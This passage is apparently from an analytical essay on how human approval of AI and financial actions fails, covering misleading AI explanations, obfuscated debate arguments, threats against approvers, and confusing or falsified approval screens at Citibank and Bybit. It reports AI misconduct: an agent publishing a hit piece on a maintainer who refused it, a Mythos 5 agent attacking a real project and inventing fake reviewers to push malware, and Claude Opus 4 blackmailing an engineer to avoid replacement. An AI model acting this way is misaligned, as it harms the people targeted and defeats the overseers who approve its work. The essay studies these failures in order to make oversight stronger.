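The researchers also used the same method to try to improve decisions, steering people towards an answer that combined the AI's prediction with independent human judgements. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. This is an awkward case for Christiano's test. A participant who learned how she had been persuaded might well object, because the scores did not describe how the AI had reached its prediction, but she would probably be glad to have made the right decision. Approvers may also be unable to tell when a system that optimises explanations for good results has stopped doing so.

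Participants rated the hostile explanations about the same as ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and most other qualities. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw the hostile explanations trusted the AI significantly less than people who saw LIME explanations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey didn't ask whether anything looked wrong.

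Explanations written in ordinary language can also preserve trust in a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people an AI's answers to exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. Each person saw ten right answers and thirty wrong ones, all with explanations by a language model, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. The answers changed along with the explanations, so the experiment, unlike Li and Yin's, doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. It also measured trust, not whether people would act on the answer.

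Participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. This main result covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76. Someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to cite their own knowledge as the reason, so the main result leaves out many of the cases in which people caught the error. Across all ratings, right answers scored nearly 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not when they had only the explanation to judge by.

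People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check them. On easy questions, their trust ratings averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and health, where the averages were 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. In mathematics, where they could follow the reasoning, they trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones. An approver is most likely to ask for an explanation when she can't judge the answer herself, and the explanation protects her least in those cases.

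Fan and colleagues varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. With the most effective combination, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than they ordinarily trusted right ones. That combination was the best of 126, so luck probably inflated the figure. The general pattern is more believable, and it suggests that people are less wary of dry prose with references than of a sales pitch.

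Average trust fell only slightly over the 40 questions, from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. But participants who rated several answers in a row as untrustworthy became much warier of the next one. A run of errors makes people warier only if they notice the errors, and a persuasive explanation makes them less likely to notice.

### Judging debates between AI systems

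If one AI system's argument can mislead an approver, a second system might point out what is wrong with it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method based on this idea, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. The judge can know less about the subject than the debaters, but the method works only if true arguments have an advantage in persuading the judge.

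In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found a kind of argument that removes this advantage. An obfuscated argument, as they called it, contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. A small-scale example is the trick proof that 1 = 2, which hides a division by zero. Readers know that the conclusion is false and that one of a few lines must be wrong. In a serious debate, the judge doesn't know whether the conclusion is false, and the argument may be far longer.

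Suppose a 100-step argument that a chemical plant is safe contains one bad step. An honest debater has other grounds for thinking the plant unsafe but can't find the mistake. If the judge has time to examine only one step thoroughly, and the debater has to choose it at random, they will find the flaw 1% of the time. The debater can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about an equally long argument that is sound. The judge will therefore reject sound arguments if she rejects every long argument that meets this complaint, and accept unsound ones if she accepts every argument until someone finds a mistake.

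A cleverer honest debater helps only if finding the flaw in an argument is no harder than building the argument. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, because a search for arguments that survive questioning will favour those with well-hidden flaws. A judge who knew that an argument came from such a search would not think it should convince her, so it fails Christiano's test. But she can't tell which of the two arguments in front of her is one of these just from knowing that they exist.

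Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. Fan and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which people who watched two language models debate could identify a model's errors, even on questions beyond their own expertise. How much debate appears to help depends on what researchers compare it with. In one common comparison, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Always believing this adviser gives the judge the right answer 50% of the time, which a debate can easily beat. If the adviser instead gives its own best answer and is right 75% of the time, always believing it gives the judge the right answer 75% of the time.

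Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used this harder comparison. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult a language model. Half of the participants also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each answer. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers. A one-turn debate gives neither side a chance to reply, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

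Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations with the model were associated with more wrong answers, and people did best when they didn't consult it at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model, though another explanation is that people talked longer about questions they found hard. Believing the model whenever you don't know the answer can look like successful supervision. If someone knows 30 answers out of 100 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 70% of which are right, the combined score is 79 (30 + 49). But that person has caught none of the model's errors on the other 70 questions, and would know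 fewer answers on a harder set.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and asked each to answer 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Half also received questions from the same model to guide their research, but this gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

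## Threats and pressure against the person who approves

Someone who gives in to a threat may still know the right answer, unlike someone who believes a wrong answer because of a misleading explanation. For example, a driving examiner might pass a dangerous driver because he mentioned her children's school. She has judged his driving correctly, but she is afraid of what he might do to her children if she fails him.

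Many remedies for trickery therefore don't help here. Training would make the examiner better at recognising bad drivers, which she can already do. Christiano's test for arguments doesn't help either, because she already understands how the threat works. The threat is still a bad input, because she would fail the driver if nobody could punish her for it.

### When an approver gives in

An approver gives in to a threat when p × H is greater than c, where p is the probability that refusing will bring about the threatened harm, H is the size of that harm to her, and c is the harm she personally suffers from a wrong approval. Suppose a driver threatens an examiner, who sees a 10% chance that he would act on the threat if she refused to pass him, and rates the harm at 200 on her own scale. The expected harm from refusing is then 0.1 × 200 = 20. If she rates the bad conscience and risk of disciplinary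 action from passing him at 10, she passes him.

The expected harm to the agency that employs her and to other people on the road might be 10,000. The condition leaves this out because she doesn't bear it, but it would matter if she cared about it even slightly. If she counts only 0.2% of it as her own, her loss from passing him rises from 10 to 30, and she fails him. Most people presumably count some of the harm to others, so the condition is too pessimistic if c includes only the fear of being caught. The condition also assumes that she calculates, which frightened people may not do.

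An employer can raise c, the approver's expected loss from a wrong approval, by punishing wrong approvals, but the effect depends on how likely it is to detect them. A penalty of 200 with a 5% chance of detection adds only 10 to c. An attacker can also add a bribe to a threat that is too weak alone. If c is 25, a threat that makes her expect to lose 20 by refusing fails on its own but succeeds with a bribe of 6. Without the threat, the bribe would have to be more than 25.

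*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), Spanish for "silver or lead", models groups that use both bribes and threats to influence public officials. In the model, threats make public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it. Corruption is more frequent and politicians are less able when threats are easier to carry out or officials control more resources. The model also predicts that protecting officials from accusations of corruption will reduce corruption where the courts are weak, presumably because groups can punish officials with false accusations. These predictions are theoretical, but the one about who seeks office applies easily to other approvers. If examiners regularly face threats, for example, some of the conscientious ones will find other work.

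Successful threats also cost less than bribes. A bribe of 20 costs the briber 20 each time someone accepts it, but a threat that works need not be carried out, so it costs almost nothing. Someone could threaten a hundred examiners and have to act only against those who refused. Violence is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure approvers are under, because if every examiner in a town gave in, none would be injured. The attacker's difficulty is getting examiners to believe him. Once an examiner has refused, hurting her takes effort and risk and no longer gets him his licence, so she has some reason to think he won't do it.

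### The pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils

Volunteers who maintain free software are unusually exposed to threats and pressure. A maintainer decides which proposed changes enter a program, often alone, without pay and under a real name. If the maintainer approves something harmful, strangers who use the program suffer most of the damage.

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in widely used versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he lost control of the project. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful changes. The following April, someone posting as Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's changes was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, someone posting as Dennis Ens asked whether a related project was still maintained.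 Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might have a bigger role in future.

The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer, and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar accused him of stifling the project. Ens sympathised with him about his health and suggested he hand over part of the work. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

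Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says people widely regard the accounts as sock puppets, false identities that someone uses to support their own side.

The complaints themselves harmed Collin, though nobody threatened to hurt him, and they were almost certain to continue for as long as he ran the project alone. In the condition above, a certain harm of 20 counts the same as a 10% chance of a harm of 200. Collin also had no reason to think that accepting Tan was a mistake, so c was close to zero and even mild pressure could have been enough. The attack combined pressure with trickery, because Tan's honest work made giving in look like good management.

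*Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure on Collin worked, but he might have accepted a competent volunteer anyway, perhaps some months later. He clearly needed help, and he first mentioned a bigger role for Tan after only a few complaints, before the worst emails.

Tan could change the program directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. As The Intercept (2024) explains, a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, so once Collin had accepted Tan in that role, Tan's code needed no further approval. In February 2024 Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. In late March, more accounts with no other trace online urged Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the latest release, and Debian did so within two days. The day after that, the developer Andres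 Freund discovered the backdoor, and Debian withdrew the release.

### An AI agent that attacked a maintainer after he refused

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. PC Gamer reports that the task was open only to human contributors and that the account belonged to an AI agent. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

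The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reposted, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator's account is hard to check because it is anonymous, and the operator had an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved.

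The attack also led to new falsehoods. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written. The site then admitted that AI had fabricated them.

The post followed the refusal, so it was a punishment, not a threat. It may still work as a threat against the next maintainer who is about to reject an agent's proposal and remembers what happened to Shambaugh. If the maintainer rates the harm of such an attack at 200 and expects one per thousand refusals, the expected loss from refusing is 0.2, which hardly matters. If one refusal in twenty leads to an attack, the expected loss is 10, the same as the examiner's loss from her wrong approval. People usually doubt a threat because carrying it out is too much trouble, but that reason is much weaker when an agent can write a hostile post in minutes. Publicity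 can also protect the target. Shambaugh published his own account, and both Willison and PC Gamer told the story from his side.

### Invented support for harmful code

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get harmful code approved by inventing people who supported it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. An agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to solve the task as intended, then targeted a real project called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent mistakenly treated infecting this project as a way to gain control of a computer in the test.

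A user called miraholt31 proposed a change to myNetwork. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* recounts how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas and a stranger to the project's maintainer, posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware. miraholt31 insisted that it was harmless. A second account, presented as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, said that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. An AI agent controlled both accounts. A summary of its reasoning, reproduced by Willison (August 2026), shows that it delayed the second account's comment so that the support would look independent.

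A false supporter can change what a reasonable person believes. Suppose the maintainer starts out thinking the code is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and that an independent reviewer is right 80% of the time. After Demir's warning alone, the maintainer should think it 80% likely that the code is harmful. If Brandt looks like a second independent reviewer, her endorsement cancels the warning and returns the probability to 50%. One more invented reviewer would lower it to 20%. An agent can easily create these identities, but Demir was the only person who had examined the code and said so.

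Demir told Reuters that the replies had made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and kept to his view. The agent had also emailed the maintainer under false names, but the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". It helped greatly that anyone with the right precautions could test the code, regardless of who supported or opposed it, whereas Collin had no such test for whether Jia Tan was honest.

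In its report, AISI credits human vigilance and says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir, who found the proposal by chance.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). Only the most serious case involved using false identities to pressure a maintainer. In some runs, mistaken instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This only partly explains its behaviour, because it acted similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

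Anthropic later replayed the test from a chosen point in the run that had gone wrong. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Because of that starting point, the 83% is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in general. The difference between models is more informative because it suggests that the situation alone did not produce the behaviour.

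### Blackmail in a simulation

Optimising for human approval seems less likely to produce threats than tricks, at least in ordinary RLHF. A chatbot would have no means of harming a paid rater, so a threat would have almost no credibility and would make the answer look bad. A reward model can't be frightened, but it would learn from any ratings that people gave under threat. The risk is greater with agents that can read a person's email, open accounts and publish what they write.

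In 2025, Anthropic tested how its model Claude Opus 4 would act towards a fictional engineer who was responsible for replacing it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model read emails hinting that a newer model might soon replace it, then threatened to leak private information about the engineer unless the replacement was stopped. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values. The engineer was in effect the approver, because the replacement depended on his decision.

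The scenario was artificial. Anthropic supplied both a motive for blackmail and the material for it, and few real inboxes would contain both. The 84% rate therefore applies only to this scenario and doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use. The model may also have treated the scenario as fiction and acted in the way that seemed to fit the plot.

Later work on Mythos 5 weakens the part of the objection about fiction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the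 model reasons that the test is a simulation. However, they studied deception and hacking rather than blackmail, and their results don't address the complaint that Anthropic's scenario was unusually convenient for a blackmailer.

The simulation also can't show whether a real engineer would have given in, and the security of human approval depends on that. The evidence on this is thin. Collin gave way to pressure that may not have been decisive, the maintainer of myNetwork refused, and Shambaugh faced an attack only after he had decided. Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and they are probably not typical, since people who give in to a threat have good reason to keep quiet about it. Experiments could help only partly, because researchers can't ethically make volunteers fear for their children, and the threat of losing a pound in a game may reveal little about what the examiner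 would do. The condition p × H > c is therefore useful for working out what might help an approver, but it hasn't been tested as a prediction of how people behave.

### What shared approval, delay and anonymity change

Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that after AISI's announcement, cybersecurity specialists warned about approval that depends on one person's judgement. Requiring two people to agree looks like a large improvement, because if each would give in to a threat 30% of the time, independently of the other, both would give in only 9% of the time.

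That figure is probably too optimistic. An attacker who can threaten one person by email can send the same threat to two, and whatever makes the first believe it may well convince the second. Sharing a decision can also dilute responsibility. If five approvers each feel only a fifth of the responsibility for a wrong approval, the examiner's 10 becomes 2, and a threat worth 5, which she would have resisted alone, is enough to sway each of them. If all five must agree, though, one stubborn member can stop the approval, but then becomes the obvious target.

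The additional approvers must also be people the attacker can't supply or mislead. Jia Tan was the second maintainer of XZ Utils, and Lena Brandt was offered to the maintainer of myNetwork as a second reviewer. Honest approvers can also fail together if they all rely on the same false display.

A compulsory wait gives a threatened person time to tell the police or a colleague, and it gives outsiders time to notice a problem. Demir needed that time to find the harmful change, post his warning and test the code. But a wait works badly against the kind of pressure Collin faced, because the attackers' main complaint was the delay. If each day of hostile emails counts as a harm of 1 to a maintainer, holding out for ten days does as much harm as the examiner's wrong approval.

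Anonymity weakens the threat more directly. The driver can't threaten an examiner he can't identify. Even if he knows who sits on a panel, a secret vote hides who opposed him, so he can only threaten to punish every member if the panel fails him. Suppose this punishment would again do each member 20 units of harm, and one member's vote has a 20% chance of deciding the result. By voting to pass him, she reduces her expected harm from the threat by only 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she thinks he should fail, and voting against her own judgement would itself do her 10 units of harm whatever the panel decides, she will vote to fail him.

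But part of that 10 may be the fear of being caught, which a secret vote also removes. If 7 of the 10 came from the risk of disciplinary action and only 3 from conscience, the threat worth 4 is now enough. So secrecy protects an approver with a strong conscience, but it also makes a careless or corrupt one harder to find. A driving agency could reduce the problem by keeping a sealed record of each vote that only an inspector may open, as long as the driver cannot threaten the inspector.

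## Approval screens that mislead: Citibank in 2020 and Bybit in 2025

Organisations often require several people to approve a large payment. This makes threats and bribes harder to use, and one approver may notice a slip that another missed. The protection depends on the approvers making different mistakes. At Citibank in 2020 and at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, several people approved a disastrous payment that none of them intended, and in each case they had all relied on the same screen.

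### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million of its own money to companies that had lent to the cosmetics firm Revlon. Citibank sued to get the money back, so the court opinions describe the mistake in unusual detail. This account follows the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an appeal ruling that takes most of its facts from the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

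Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon that was due in 2023, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day, about $7.8 million. Revlon did not intend this payment to include any principal, the money it had borrowed.

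Flexcube, Citibank's loan payment program, had no simple way of doing this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The program would then pay all the lenders their interest. By default it would also wire them the principal, so staff had to override that setting and direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

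The override had several boxes, each with a field for an account number. Under Citibank's manual, staff had to tick three of them, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account in each. The employee who entered the payment used only PRINCIPAL. His mistake is easy to understand, because he wanted to redirect the principal and one box had that name. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says the screenshot clearly shows the principal going to an internal account.

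Citibank required "six-eye" approval, in which one person enters a payment, a second checks it and a third gives final approval. All three believed that setting PRINCIPAL alone was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The first employee emailed the second that the principal would go there, and the second repeated this to the third, a senior manager in Delaware, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." Both later approvers had this explanation before they approved the settings, and without it one of them might have looked up what the settings did.

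Before the second employee released the payment, a warning told him that money would leave the bank, and he clicked to continue. The warning didn't give the amount or distinguish interest from principal. He expected the interest to leave the bank, and the same warning would have appeared if all three boxes had been set correctly, so it gave him no reason to suspect a mistake. If it had included the amount, he would have seen a figure more than a hundred times larger than he expected.

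The figure did appear afterwards, in screenshots that listed $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". The employee who had entered the payment saw nothing wrong, because he assumed the money had gone into the wash account.

The second employee found the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. He still misunderstood the boxes, but this record showed the money that had left the bank. He and his colleagues first suspected a technical fault. The senior manager warned his team that Flexcube was "not working properly", and learned only later that day that the program had followed their settings.

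### What the courts decided

Citibank asked for the principal back, and managers representing about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had good reason to keep it, since investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and the loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

In February 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but it makes an exception for some creditors who received what they were owed, did nothing dishonest to cause the payment and had no notice of the mistake. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect a bank like Citibank of such a large error. If he was right, Citibank's reputation for careful checking made the mistaken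 payment more convincing to the lenders.

On 8 September 2022 the Second Circuit set this judgment aside because the loan wasn't due for another three years and the managers had notice of the mistake. Revlon would have had to announce an early repayment in advance, and the statements that Citibank sent with the money mentioned only interest. At one firm, an employee had asked colleagues whether there might be a mistake, although she later testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the payment. None of the ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon whether there had been a mistake. The court refused to rehear the case that October, according to Equipment Finance Advisor's *Inquiry Notice Resolves the Billion Dollar Blunder* (2022).

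A confusing screen caused another error at the same bank in 2024. Four payments totalling $280 had got stuck on their way to a customer's account in Brazil, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The employee failed to delete 15 zeros that were already in the amount field, according to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025), and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. According to Lake's *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (2025), two employees missed the error before a third caught it, and the bank said neither it nor the client had been harmed.

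In both cases, an employee doing an unusual task had to undo a default setting. Such omissions are probably hard for a second person to catch, because a reviewer who doesn't know a step is necessary can't notice that it is missing. But the third employee's success in 2024 shows that extra approvers sometimes help.

### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether, a digital currency. Half an hour later his chief financial officer called to say that all of the exchange's ether was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

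The money came from a cold wallet, an account whose secret keys the owner keeps offline. To approve a payment, a signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature, a number calculated from the exact data of the instruction. The network checks that the signatures match the data, but it cannot check what the signers thought the data meant.

Bybit managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a service for accounts that need several signatures, and required at least three. Signers read about a proposed transfer on Safe's web page, then confirmed it on a wallet device or program. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, conclude that the web page showed the transfer Bybit intended, while the signers' wallets received a different instruction, which gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. They had no recording of the signers' screens and inferred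 what the page showed from the altered software, but the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* gives the same account.

The signatures were valid, so the network carried out the instruction. The signers had approved it in the same sense that the airport travellers with the broken red button had given the toilets a good rating.

The signers did have one chance to notice, because the request in each signer's wallet contained the real instruction. Rivas and colleagues reproduced it beside an ordinary one. The two looked slightly different, but both included long strings of characters that few people could interpret. The most important difference was a single digit, which determined whether Bybit's wallet would make an ordinary payment or let an outside program act with the wallet's authority. Even a signer who understood that digit might have approved the request, because Bybit had made a legitimate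 transaction of the same type on 14 January.

Some wallet devices can't display even this much, so their owners have to "blind sign", or approve an instruction without seeing what it contains. It isn't clear which devices Bybit's signers used. American Banker quotes Zhou as saying that the display for such transfers "shows a lot of code". He began to say that he hadn't fully checked something, then cut himself off. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* likewise reports that the signers didn't verify the full details on the hardware device.

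### The dispute between Bybit and Safe

Safe said at first that it had found no evidence that its official web page had been compromised. Investigators working for Bybit then traced the false display to Safe's systems. The security firm Sygnia, quoted in DL News, found malicious code coming from Safe's infrastructure and no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit (2025) cited these findings as confirmation that its own systems were sound, and said the attackers had totally deceived its signers.

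In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the Safe{Wallet} team acknowledged that attackers had compromised a developer's machine. The team stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or in its smart contracts, the programs on the network that hold and move the money. A person familiar with the matter told CoinDesk (2025) that the theft would have been impossible if Bybit had not blind signed. Changpeng Zhao, founder of rival exchange Binance, criticised Safe's statement but also asked whether the signers had verified the transaction properly, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

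Both companies' factual claims can be true. Safe's source code may have had no flaws and Bybit's own computers may have been untouched, but Bybit's signers saw an altered page delivered by Safe's service. Bybit's approval procedure relied on that page to show its executives what they were signing, so the page was part of Bybit's implementation of human judgement even though Safe ran it.

Rivas and colleagues criticise the signers for trusting the web page without checking the message carefully, but they also say that people are highly likely to blind sign and that a security plan should allow for it. The second point seems the fairer way to judge Bybit, because a procedure for executives is badly designed if it is safe only when they can read code. Zhou later said he regretted not strengthening the exchange's defences sooner (Oman Observer, 2025). The security researcher Taylor Monahan thought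 the theft was entirely predictable, given how long the industry had tolerated blind signing, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

### Confusing displays and false displays

Citibank's screen was confusing, but it correctly showed which boxes the employee had ticked. Anyone who knew the rule in the manual could have seen that two more needed ticking, so better training, more time or a more suspicious approver would have helped.

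None of these would have helped a Bybit signer who looked only at Safe's web page, because she needed information from another source. If she had spent an hour checking the amount and destination on that page, she would have become more confident that the transfer was correct.

Citibank's payment screen was an ordinary bad input, and the bank could have discovered the problem by giving the task to ten employees and counting how many ticked only PRINCIPAL. Bybit faced an adversarial input built for a few particular people. The altered web page behaved normally except when Bybit was about to move money from the targeted wallet, so a tester with any other account would have found nothing wrong.

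But the theft from Bybit also depended on a confusing display. Although the attackers controlled the web page, the true instruction still reached the signers' wallets. The signers relied on the web page because they could read it more easily than the wallet display. If every wallet had displayed a plain warning that the instruction would give a stranger control of the account, the false web page would probably have failed to deceive them.

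### Why three approvals can be worth only one

Suppose each of three approvers accepts 1% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a bad payment with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they make exactly the same mistakes because they all trust one display, the probability is one in 100, so the second and third approvers don't reduce the risk.

Real cases usually lie between these extremes, but even a small shared source of error removes most of the benefit of having several approvers. Suppose that only a tenth of each approver's mistakes come from the shared screen, so that it misleads everyone at once on one bad payment in 1,000. The three approvers then fail together on slightly more than one bad payment in 1,000, about a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate for independent mistakes. Adding a hundred more approvers with the same screen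 would hardly lower this rate.

| How the three approvers' mistakes are related | Chance that all three accept a bad payment |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One tenth shared | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Completely shared | 1 in 100 |
| Two share a display, the third uses a separate one | 1 in 10,000 |

Moving one of the three approvers to a separate display makes the procedure a hundred times safer than leaving all three on the same one, if that person's mistakes are then independent of the other two's, as assumed in the last row.

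An error rate of 1% is also too low for the Citibank payment. All three employees believed the same wrong rule about the boxes, so each was almost certain to approve, as a fourth colleague with the same belief would have been. The bank lacked someone who understood the boxes differently or looked at different evidence.

Requiring several signatures does protect against other dangers, such as a thief stealing one signer's key or an executive taking the money alone. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* argues that this protection fails when an attacker can manipulate what the signers see. Organisations may easily overlook this, because the record shows three genuine signatures whether the signers examined three sources of evidence or all relied on one.

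### Clicks that people didn't mean as approval

Both incidents are single cases, and nobody can rerun them with a better screen to see what would have changed. A controlled study of clickjacking comes closer to measuring how often a misleading display works. In clickjacking, a person clicks what seems to be one thing, and the click counts as consent to something else.

In *Clickjacking: Attacks and Defenses* (2012), Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues tested several versions of the attack on 2,064 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one test, 43% of participants gave a website access to their webcam while they thought they were using something else on the page. In another, a request for access to private data appeared just as people were double-clicking, and 47% approved it with the second click. The most successful version used a game that rewarded fast clicking. A button that could reveal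 the player's identity appeared where the next target should have been, and 98% of players clicked it.

Most of these people probably never considered the request. The double-click and the game both relied on the screen changing in the short delay between deciding to click and clicking. Being cleverer or knowing more about webcams and privacy would have made little difference.

The researchers also tested a defence in which the browser accepts a click on a sensitive button only if the button is fully visible and has been there for a moment. They found it very effective against the attacks that relied on a misleading display. The defence does not depend on users being more careful, and a pause of well under a second barely slows them down.

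The rates depend on the tasks the researchers designed. Participants had little at stake, and the game pushed them to click as fast as they could. Someone releasing a large payment would presumably click more slowly. The study is better evidence that a recorded "yes" may involve no decision than of how often this happens at work.

### Approval fatigue

Repetition can have a similar effect without any trick. People who see the same request many times stop reading it, which researchers call habituation. Citibank's warning that money would leave the bank was likely to have this effect, because the vast majority of the payments that staff made with Flexcube were meant to go to third parties.

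*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) measured how repetition affects attention, using a pop-up box that participants had to dismiss again and again. The researchers then changed the text in one part of the box and recorded who responded. With an ordinary box, the share of people who responded after many repetitions was about a third of the share after few. A Bybit signer who had approved dozens of similar transfers and then received one with a different digit was in a similar position.

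The researchers also tried several ways of drawing attention to the text. Some became less effective after many repetitions, but the two that forced people to interact with the text before continuing did not. A bank could apply this by having the second approver type the amount that should be paid out, using the original instruction. At Citibank, the approver would have typed $7.8 million, and the program could have refused to send $902 million.

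Varying the appearance of a warning also seems to help. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people became less likely to heed warnings about phone apps, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

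The same problem now affects people who supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Many of these agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command, and a user may see dozens of requests in an afternoon. In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and cited approval fatigue as a reason for handing some decisions to an automatic check.

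That figure doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect approver would still accept 99.9% of all requests. To find out how well people are checking, a company would have to mix in some requests it knew to be bad and measure the share that got through, as the hospital did with its simulated phishing emails. That share is the false positive rate, which can be very high even when the overall approval rate looks reasonable.

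Frequent requests can also make approvers more likely to fail together. If three tired people each approve a payment partly because the other two are checking it, their mistakes are no longer independent, even if each person uses a separate screen.

### Independent displays and readable signing

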